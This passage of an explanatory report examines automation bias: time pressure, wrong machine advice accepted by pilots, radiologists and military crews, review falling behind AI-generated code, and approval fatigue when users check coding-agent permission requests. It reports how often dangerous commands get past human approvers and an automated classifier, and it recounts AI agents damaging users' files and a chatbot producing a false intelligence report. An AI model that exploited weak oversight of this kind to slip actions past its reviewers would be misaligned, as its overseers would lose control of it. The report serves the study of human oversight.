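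Even this small difference may not be entirely due to people following the AI more. People seldom give the same estimate twice, and the formula counts any change as weight on the advice, even a change away from it. If hurried estimates vary more between rounds, the measured weight rises even if the AI has no more influence. A group that did both rounds without AI would have shown how large this effect is.

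A companion paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), gives weights of 0.49 and 0.55. These come from the same number of estimates on the same task, apparently in the same experiment, so they are not independent evidence. The countdown barely changed how confident the pathologists felt (3.63 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.65).

Rosbach and colleagues counted accepted errors using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum a sample needs for one kind of DNA sequencing. They counted an error as accepted when the pathologist's first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold, but the AI's estimate and the pathologist's final estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% in each case.

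In these cases, the final estimate was on average 27.8 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 points without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure made the accepted errors worse but no more frequent. However, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, because each condition had only 19 cases and individual errors varied widely.

The AI reduced the average error across all estimates. Without it, the countdown raised the average error from 13.6 points to 15.3. With it, the average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. However, pathologists who switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold overturned 38 correct judgments and corrected only 29 wrong ones. An aid can therefore make estimates more accurate on average while adding mistakes at the threshold that determines what happens to the patient.

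More experienced people relied on the AI less. Each step up the study's four experience categories, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15, lowered the weight on advice by 0.06, as much as the countdown raised it. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier research is divided, and cite Rieger and Manzey's X-ray experiments as a case in which hurried people relied on the aid less.

### Military tasks with seconds to decide

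Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, had people assign uninhabited vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting an aid's advice. Participants had 25 seconds for some decisions and 12 for others, and the researchers varied how much the aid revealed about its reasoning. According to Salatino and colleagues, participants detected fewer of the aid's errors when they had 12 seconds. A shorter limit also led people to accept more bad advice in Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment.

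In an experiment by Salatino and colleagues, 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators. They had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies, with and without an AI's recommendation. The right choice was clear in some scenarios, but in others an attack put civilians or infrastructure at risk, while holding back could endanger allied troops.

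The participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly did not, and 60% of the moral dilemmas. The researchers report no effect of the time limit or the AI on these percentages. People may still have followed the AI, because if it recommended an attack in about 60% of the dilemmas, they could have followed it every time without changing the percentage. The researchers do not report how often people agreed with the AI or what they did when it was wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether officers follow an AI more when they are hurried.

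Participants felt slightly less responsible for their choices when they used the AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it, and at 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with four. Salatino and colleagues take the lower rating under time pressure as support for the idea that pressure may lead to overreliance. But that average includes trials without the AI, in which people had no advice to rely on. They may have felt less responsible because they had little time to consider their choices.

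### When following is the right response to a deadline

If a person and an aid give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Let u be the person's accuracy in the time available and r the aid's accuracy. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that the aid is right when they disagree is

r(1 − u) / [r(1 − u) + u(1 − r)]

When a person and a decision aid disagree, the aid is right more than 50% of the time if it is more accurate than the person. With Hua and colleagues' figures, it is right in 88% of disagreements for people who had two seconds and 85% for those who had ten. Participants should therefore have followed the aid in most disagreements at every time limit. Their main mistake was following it too little, since they did so in only about half.

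A deadline makes more difference when the person and the aid are similarly accurate. Someone who is right 80% of the time should rarely defer to an aid that is right 70% of the time, because the aid is right in only 37% of their disagreements. If hurry lowers the person's accuracy to 60%, the aid is right in 61% of them. The same person should then follow advice that they would be right to reject with more time.

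This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. A screener who sees nothing suspicious while the aid shows red can open the bag, which takes a few minutes. A screener who has seen what looks like a knife should open the bag even if the aid shows green. But an air-defence officer should not fire when a "hostile" label is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

An aid with high average accuracy can still perform poorly in some kinds of case. Suppose it is right in 99% of 900 routine cases and 59% of 100 unusual ones, which makes 95% overall. A hurried operator who is right 65% of the time in both kinds of case should follow the aid only in the routine ones. Following it becomes dangerous if the emergencies that leave people only seconds are also the ones its designers did not foresee. An operator with five seconds may then do better to check whether the case looks normal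 than to try to solve the whole problem again.

If people always follow a decision aid, nobody catches its mistakes, even where following is the most accurate policy. Hua and colleagues' participants would have raised their accuracy with two seconds from 77.6% to 92.3% if they had always followed the system. An employer who wants people to catch the aid's errors has to give them something the aid lacks, such as time to look again or a chance to question the traveller.

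## Wrong machine advice that people accept

People who have something the aid lacks do not always use it. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Students had gauges that were always right and an aid that was sometimes wrong. Although the researchers told them this, the students often followed the aid when the gauges contradicted it.

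### Students with perfect gauges and an imperfect aid

Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when a gauge went into its red zone, and pressed another when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. It gave no notice of six events, where students could make omission errors, and a wrong instruction on the other six, where they could make commission errors. The table shows the average number of correct responses.

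| Events | Number | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Aid silent or wrong | 12 | 11.8 | 5.6 |
| All | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The aid improved results overall, adding about 11 correct responses and removing about six. If it had failed on 20 events instead of 12 and the students had behaved the same way, the losses would have roughly equalled the gains.

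Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, compared with 3% for students without it. So the aid made people worse at noticing things they could easily see. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed them 65% of the time. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

On average, these students estimated that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Students who made more errors were more likely to say that the aid had let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map (the correlation was 0.66 for commission errors and 0.44 for omission errors). They answered this question afterwards, so some may have been explaining behaviour that had another cause.

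In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Having a partner made no significant difference to either kind of error. The partners also had to solve arithmetic problems, which may have kept them from watching closely, but copilots have other work too.

Professionals make commission errors too. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the engine's other indications were normal. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there.

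### How the aid's mistake becomes the operator's

Operators often see an aid's output before they have formed a view, so it becomes their first guess. Air-defence officers tend to make conflicting data fit their own first guesses, and they may also make it fit a wrong label on a screen.

Aids also influence where people look. Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues showed this in 2004 with software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). Twenty readers examined 60 sets of images with the software's marks, and 19 others examined the same sets without them. The researchers chose sets with many cancers that the software had marked wrongly or not at all. Readers with the marks found fewer cancers than those without, and the gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark correctly. A reader who goes from mark to mark has less reason to study the rest of the image.

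A good aid also makes searching seem less necessary. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that people neglect to monitor automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and novices do this, and simple practice does not prevent it. Skipping a check is often a sensible use of attention. An officer who has checked 200 correct labels and has a radio call waiting will probably lose nothing by skipping the next check, but the officer cannot tell from the label itself whether it needs checking.

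Finally, operators who adopt an aid's answer can mistake their agreement with it for independent support. Suppose that friendly and hostile tracks are equally common, and that an officer and an aid are each right 80% of the time. When they judge independently and agree, they are right 94% of the time. If the officer has merely adopted the aid's label, it still has only an 80% chance of being right, though the officer may feel just as sure.

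Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it hides these differences and can lead organisations to choose the wrong remedy. A warning to trust the aid less might help a reader who sees a tumour but dismisses it because the aid didn't mark it, though it does little for one who never looked at that part of the image. Other people, like some students in Manzey and colleagues' fault-diagnosis experiment, check everything they need to and still accept the wrong answer.

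### Pilots with an icing aid

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift, but the two kinds of stall require opposite responses. Pilots recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and from a tail stall by pulling back on the controls and raising the flaps. Pilots who follow an aid that misidentifies the stall therefore make the problem worse.

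Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, studied 27 pilots in a simulator. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed them what to do. According to Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, each pilot flew 20 approaches, with wing ice on eight, tail ice on eight and no ice on four. The aid was right 70% of the time.

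Pilots without an aid stalled in 30% of cases. Those with an aid stalled in 18% of cases when its information was accurate and 89% when it was not. With 70% of the information accurate, the average is

0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% ≈ 39%

so an aid this unreliable would cause more stalls than it prevented. By the same calculation, it would have to be right about 83% of the time just to match having no aid. This assumes that a more reliable aid would not change how pilots behave. If they trusted it more and checked it less, the stall rate after wrong information could rise further, and the aid would need to be better still.

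Wrong information did more harm with the command display than with the status display, and more harm when the pilots did not know the type of icing. Pilots can carry out an instruction without thinking about the ice, whereas a status message such as "tail ice" leaves them to choose an action, and while choosing they may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as it should. Sarter and Schroeder therefore favoured status displays in high-risk work unless an aid can be perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues made an exception for emergencies that need an immediate response, such as a stall, even if some of the instructions would be wrong. The stall figures support that exception only for aids much more reliable than the one the pilots had.

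### Better aids and costlier mistakes

Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman (2007) tested how an aid's reliability affects the harm each mistake causes. Eighteen people matched friendly units to enemy targets in a simulated command post. Some versions of the aid only organised the relevant information, while others recommended what to do. The aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

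When the more reliable aid was wrong, people made worse decisions with recommendations than with organised information. When the less reliable aid was wrong, both made decisions worse. Mary Cummings described a similar tendency in 2004 in work on redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. People accepted wrong computer recommendations without looking for information that contradicted them.

A more reliable aid is usually still the better choice, but the improvement can be smaller than its accuracy suggests. In a hypothetical example, one aid is wrong in 40 of 100 cases and people accept half of its errors, so 20 get through. A better aid is wrong in only 20 cases, but people trust it more and accept 80% of its errors, so 16 get through, which is only a fifth fewer even though the aid makes half as many errors.

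The broadest evidence on the trade-off comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, who combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Their scheme divides automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system has a higher degree of automation if it takes on later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

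For each experiment, they calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if a measure rises with every increase in automation and −1 if it always falls. Routine performance improved with more automation (average tau 0.51). When the automation broke down and people had to take over, those who had been using more of it did worse (−0.34). They also tended to understand the situation less well (−0.29). The harm was most likely when a system went from analysing information to choosing actions, and Sarter and Schroeder's two displays differed in the same way.

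The result for breakdowns rests on only nine experiments, and it concerns people who know that the automation has stopped. An operator given a wrong recommendation may have no sign that anything is amiss. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex work at all, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. That is a good reason not to apply the averages to a warship or a nuclear plant, but researchers still need to find out what happens there when the automation is wrong.

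### Why a second check can fail

An organisation that adds a human checker to a decision aid may estimate the final error rate by multiplying the aid's error rate by the share of those errors the checker misses. If the aid is wrong in 10% of cases and the checker misses 20% of those errors, 2% of all cases should end in an error. The estimate holds if the checker judges every case independently.

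Suppose instead that the checker simply follows the aid in 70% of cases. In 1,000 cases, the aid makes 100 errors. Seventy of them get through unexamined. The checker examines the other 30 and misses six, so 76 errors get through, or 7.6% of cases. In general, if the aid's error rate is e, the checker follows it without examination in a share f of cases and misses a share m of the errors in the rest, the final error rate is

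e × [f + (1 − f) × m]

The formula leaves out correct outputs that the checker wrongly rejects. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases when e is 10%.

| Share followed without examination | Errors that get through if the checker misses 20% | If the checker misses 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 60 |
| 30% | 44 | 72 |
| 70% | 76 | 88 |
| 90% | 92 | 96 |

Getting better at spotting errors helps little if a checker examines few cases. A checker who follows 70% of recommendations without examining them, and misses 20% of the errors in the rest, accepts 76 of every 100 wrong recommendations. Halving the share of errors missed to 10% lowers that total only to 73, while halving the share followed without examination to 35% lowers it to 48.

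The last column shows that independence can fail even if the checker examines everything. Someone who finds 80% of typical errors may find only 40% of this aid's errors, because the cases that are hard for the aid, such as blurred X-rays, are hard for people too. The checker and the aid would then make the same mistakes without either influencing the other.

It also matters whether the errors are random or systematic. The next update will probably correct a random error, such as a corrupted radio message that misplaces one aircraft. A systematic error recurs in every case of the same kind, as with the planning tool that had no cloud constraint. Asking a colleague who uses the same tool will only reproduce the error.

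An aid that is accurate on average can still make systematic errors that an enemy can exploit. If the aid gets most small, low-flying drones wrong and an enemy sends only those drones one night, it will be wrong about most of them, even though the officer's long experience suggests it is reliable. However, operators who discover a systematic error know when to be suspicious of the aid.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

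On the night of 22–23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado bomber returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence published a summary of its investigation in 2004.

The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. Its criteria were broad because they covered the many such missiles in use worldwide, not just those Iraq might have had. A friendly aircraft descending towards the battery could meet these criteria. The error was systematic, so the computer could have misclassified another aircraft on a similar path in the same way.

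The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and believed they were the target. The Tornado did not answer the electronic "friend or foe" query, probably because its equipment had failed. The crew's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they had no radio or data link of their own to give them a fuller picture of nearby aircraft. The investigators noted that the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change.

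Automation bias is only part of this explanation. The Vincennes crew had the right altitude on their consoles, but the Patriot crew had little information that could have corrected the missile label. The lack of a transponder reply seemed to confirm it, although an aircraft with a broken transponder would not have replied either.

On 2 April another Patriot engagement destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In a 2005 summary, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust its software. The board thought this approach suited heavy missile attacks, but it recommended more operator involvement for a war like the one in Iraq, where many friendly aircraft were flying.

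Crews who hear that a system almost never misclassifies an aircraft may wrongly conclude that its warnings are almost never false. According to the board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms, and roughly 30% of its missile warnings would have been wrong. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, and many sorties never came near a Patriot.

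### An intelligence report on a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a case in which officials had more time. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began preparing to intercept the ship.

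Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's account of how the report was produced. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

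The document's format hid the fact that its content came from a chatbot. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials treated it as regular intelligence. People who read such reports take the format as a sign that an analyst has weighed the sources. That was reasonable when writing a report took an analyst's time, but once software could produce the format in seconds, it became weak evidence of the work behind the report. If five offices had received the document and begun to prepare, an officer could have taken their activity for confirmation, although all of them were relying on the same chatbot answer.

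Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and the operation did not go ahead. Organising a boarding takes long enough for someone to ask where a claim came from, which the Patriot crew could not do in a minute. CNN did not report what prompted the closer look, so the case doesn't show that the military could reliably catch such errors.

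CNN's story relies on anonymous sources. One said that this was not an isolated case, and another said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii that supplied the information responded to CNN. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, so it is unclear whether the system misread a document or invented something. Human analysts also misidentify cargoes, and no published figures show whether AI makes this more common.

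### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured how much wrong advice affects professionals with different amounts of experience. They asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, and gave them a suggested category for each one that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, and made 12 of the 40 in the main set wrong.

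| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group was right about twice as often as the others but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. That group had only five people, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so it can't show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway.

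A later study gives less reason to rely on experience. Feiyang Yu and colleagues (2024) analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without a real AI system. Years of experience did not reliably predict which radiologists would benefit from the AI. The quality of the AI's predictions mattered much more, and inaccurate predictions made radiologists less accurate.

Similar errors can occur when a chatbot gives the advice in fluent sentences. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others. All 44 had taken a course on using AI, so general instruction did not protect those who received the wrong advice. But written cases leave out much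 of what a doctor can learn from a patient, and errors in half the cases are far more than anyone would accept from a working system.

An aid can mislead doctors in some cases and still help them find more cancers overall. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI found 338 breast cancers, compared with 262 in a group of almost the same size that had the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI was also used to select which images needed two readers, so the gain did not come only from better individual judgments. Unlike Dratsch's experiment, which measured the harm from a wrong suggestion, MASAI measured the combined effect of right and wrong suggestions at the rates at which they occurred in screening.

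### Overruling correct advice

People also reject correct machine advice. On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air-traffic controller told the airliner's crew to descend. Moments later their automatic collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb. They kept descending, while the cargo crew descended as their own system instructed, and the collision killed all 71 people on both aircraft. German investigators found that the international rules on whether to obey the controller or the system were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew's choice was less unreasonable than it looks in hindsight.

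Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023), some of whom also worked with Yu, found both failures in radiologists. The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of most of the radiologists, yet giving them the predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came from the same X-ray, so they could take its agreement as stronger confirmation than it was.

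People in Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment also followed a good system too rarely. Seeing an aid make mistakes can make people follow it even less. In experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster.

As with the officer who reviewed a planning tool's output, needless overruling can add more mistakes than the review removes, even if the operator catches every error. If an aid is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, an operator who catches all 100 errors but overrules 20% of the correct answers makes 180 mistakes, compared with 100 for the aid alone.

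## When output arrives faster than people can check it

The radiologists and pilots in those experiments had a fixed number of cases. In a real workplace, a fast tool can also change how many cases each person gets. If a tool lets a team write twice as many reports and one colleague still checks them all, that colleague has half as much time for each report, even though nobody has set a deadline.

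### How a queue creates time pressure

Suppose a reviewer needs an average of five minutes per item and can therefore handle 12 an hour. Items arrive at random moments, and some take longer than others. If μ is the number of items the reviewer can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive, the simplest formula in queueing theory gives the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review, in hours, as

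1 / (μ − λ)

With 8 arrivals an hour, the average time is 15 minutes, and with 11 it is an hour. With 13 there is no stable average, because the backlog grows by about one item an hour. After 20 eight-hour shifts, about 160 items would be waiting, or more than 13 hours of work.

The formula overestimates the delay when work is regular. If 11 items an hour arrived at even intervals and each took exactly five minutes to review, none would wait, but review work is rarely that regular.

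When a reviewer is nearly at full capacity, saving a little time on each item shortens the queue a lot. With 11 arrivals an hour, cutting the review from five minutes to four raises μ from 12 to 15 an hour and reduces the average time from arrival to completed review from an hour to 15 minutes. A reviewer who took six minutes would never catch up. A reviewer whose colleagues are complaining about delays therefore has a strong reason to skim.

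### What skimming costs

In another invented example, 5% of items are wrong, and the chance that the reviewer finds an error after t minutes is

0.9 × (1 − exp(−t/3))

The chance rises quickly at first and then levels off at 90%, because the reviewer would never find some errors. The table shows what happens in one hour if the reviewer divides the time equally among the items.

| Items per hour | Minutes per item | Share of errors caught | Errors made | Errors missed | Tool's error rate needed to keep missed errors at 0.16 |
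|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 73% | 0.6 | 0.16 | 5% |
| 24 | 2.5 | 51% | 1.2 | 0.59 | 1.4% |
| 60 | 1 | 26% | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.36% |

With five times as many items to check, the reviewer misses almost 14 times as many errors, because there are more errors to catch and the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. If the faster tool made half as many errors per item, the reviewer would still miss about seven times as many as before.

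These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on how detection improves with time. If errors are easier to see, so that the 3 in the formula becomes 1, the reviewer misses 0.06 errors an hour at the slow pace and 1.3 at the fast one. Both figures are lower than before, but the second is now about twenty times the first. If extra time made no difference to detection, missed errors would rise only in proportion to output.

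The harm also depends on the work, because some mistakes, such as a mistaken air strike, can't be undone. At 60 items an hour, almost 4% of the items that leave the reviewer are wrong, compared with a little over 1% at 12 an hour. A company that can easily undo a bad change may accept the higher error rate in return for five times the output.

### A software company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

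The company's average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing code only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to deal with.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
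| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |
| Someone merged it | 91% | 85% |

The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number tripled, so roughly nine times as many went without human review. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviews became less careful. A reviewer can read a sound change carefully and have no comments, but it is hard to see why the share of such changes would have risen so much just as reviewers got busier.

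Waiting times also changed as expected from the queue formula. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of the pull requests that received a comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to completion. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, the threshold peaked at about 66 hours and then fell again, because more and more of them skipped detailed human review.

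Reviewers do not seem to have checked the AI's code less closely than other code. Among pull requests from the same author in the same month, those the company labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. This fits the queue explanation, since all the code competed for the same reviewers' time. However, about 90% of pull requests had the AI label by the end, so there were few others to compare them with.

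### What revert rates can miss

Despite the thinner review, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository (a project's store of code).

In the invented example, halving the time per item raised missed errors 3.6-fold. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose only 1.4-fold with AI use, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the human reviewers may never have caught many bugs. Errors may also have increased without showing up in reverts.

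Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, and fewer people were looking for problems. They can also repair a fault with another change instead of reverting the first. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose an estimated 2.6-fold with AI use, faster than pull requests in general, but the researchers had no issue-tracker data to show whether these fixed old faults or new ones. A security hole or code that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for months. Even if the revert rate stays constant, tripling the volume of changes triples the number of bad ones.

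The company was also an unusually favourable case, because it had many new projects and did not limit spending on AI tools. The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the size of the productivity gain is uncertain too. The study is good evidence that human review can fall behind output, but weak evidence about how many extra faults result.

### Review in open-source projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports a similar change in public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. It compares the first quarter of 2024, before AI coding agents were common, with late 2025 to mid-2026. By the end, the median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code.

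People still formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 level on those pull requests, and to 36% on those with detectable AI use. If contributors write 183% more code and reviewers write as many comments as before, the rate falls to about 35% of its earlier level. The decline could therefore mean that reviewers were doing about as much work as before on far more code. It could also mean that AI-written code is wordier, or that automated checks now catch small faults that people used to point out.

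People reviewed the smallest share of pull requests from 42 accounts that each had at least 300 merged in a single quarter. That share fell from about 50% to below 30%. Bodkin and colleagues picked these accounts by volume and not by AI use, so some may have been submitting routine updates that needed little review.

Other research on public projects gives mixed evidence about how closely people check code written with AI. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review, and those from contributors with little stake in the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments than human ones, although people merged them faster. More comments may mean that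 reviewers paid closer attention or that the code had more problems.

### Approving what a coding agent does

Besides writing code, coding agents run commands, install software and open files, and many ask the user's permission first. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes the result in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* as "approval fatigue", in which people who approve many requests gradually stop paying close attention. A developer who spent ten seconds on each of 300 requests would need 50 minutes.

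Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. For a better test, the company paid 1,053 testers and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated classifier, which the company wanted to use in place of manual approval, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

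The two checks together would have done hardly better than the classifier alone. Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the combined catch rate would have been 89.6%. They caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed and 15% of those it blocked, which suggests that the same commands tended to get past both. The size of this difference is uncertain because testers caught only six of the missed commands.

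Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely reason, but people who approve everything quickly may also be more likely to reach their fiftieth request. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where a bad command could have damaged their work. Developers may be more careful on the job, but even if they rejected several times the testers' overall 13.6%, they could still miss half the dangerous commands.

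Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but 3% of its permission requests. Plans come up less often and concern what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent does. To judge a command, the user has to know what it will do, and the request may not make that clear.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of AI agents causing problems with files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a script doesn't show what the script contains. Because the reports include only cases that went wrong, they can't show how risky automatic approval is in general.

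People who review one kind of output carefully do not always review another kind carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than others. They may use agents more, which would expose them to more incidents and give them more requests to answer. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence that someone trusts an agent.

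### Targeting in the 2026 Iran war

Military staff who approve air strikes face the same problem with far more at stake. The United States began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. According to an opinion article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, the military's Maven Smart System helped generate and prioritise targets during the war. Palantir built Maven, which ran Anthropic's AI model Claude.

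The article repeats a widely cited figure of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours and divides the day by 1,000 to get about 86 seconds per targeting decision. This figure doesn't measure how long anyone actually took. If ten teams worked at the same time, each would have more than 14 minutes per target. Staff can also choose and review fixed targets, such as airfields, long before a war begins.

No one can work out the time spent on each decision from the number of strikes without also knowing how many people reviewed the targets and when they did the work. If each target needs 30 minutes of a lawyer's time, 1,000 targets need 500 hours, or 63 lawyers working eight-hour shifts. A force with that many lawyers, or one that had finished most of the reviews in advance, could strike 1,000 targets in a day without rushing, but a force with six lawyers and a new list every morning would have to rush.

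### AI's part in civilian harm

On the first day of the war, a US missile struck a girls' school in southern Iran. *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, from the Iranian news agency Mehr News, reports that more than 170 people were killed, most of them schoolgirls. It quotes a US senator as saying there was "no reason to believe" that targeting in the war had involved AI, but that she needed to know for a fact.

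Her statement conflicts with the War on the Rocks account of Maven's use in the war. Neither establishes that AI had any part in selecting the school. The senator was also worried about strikes based on ten-year-old data. An out-of-date record can lead to the same mistake whether a human planner or a computer uses it. AI could still have contributed indirectly if it gave the same staff more targets to approve and left them less time to compare old records with recent images, but this is only a hypothesis about the school strike.

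In September 2026 Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials about this wider risk. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports their concern that the Pentagon had prioritised adopting AI over governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations. The lawmakers asked for an investigation, and their letter does not establish that such operations took place. The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo is better evidence that AI errors can reach commanders, but officials stopped that operation in time.

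A congressional hearing on 16 September took up the same concerns. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that involve AI. Oliverio also describes an inspector general's criticism that the military's programme for reducing civilian harm had been weakened, and says there are limited ways to tell whether AI contributed to a particular case.

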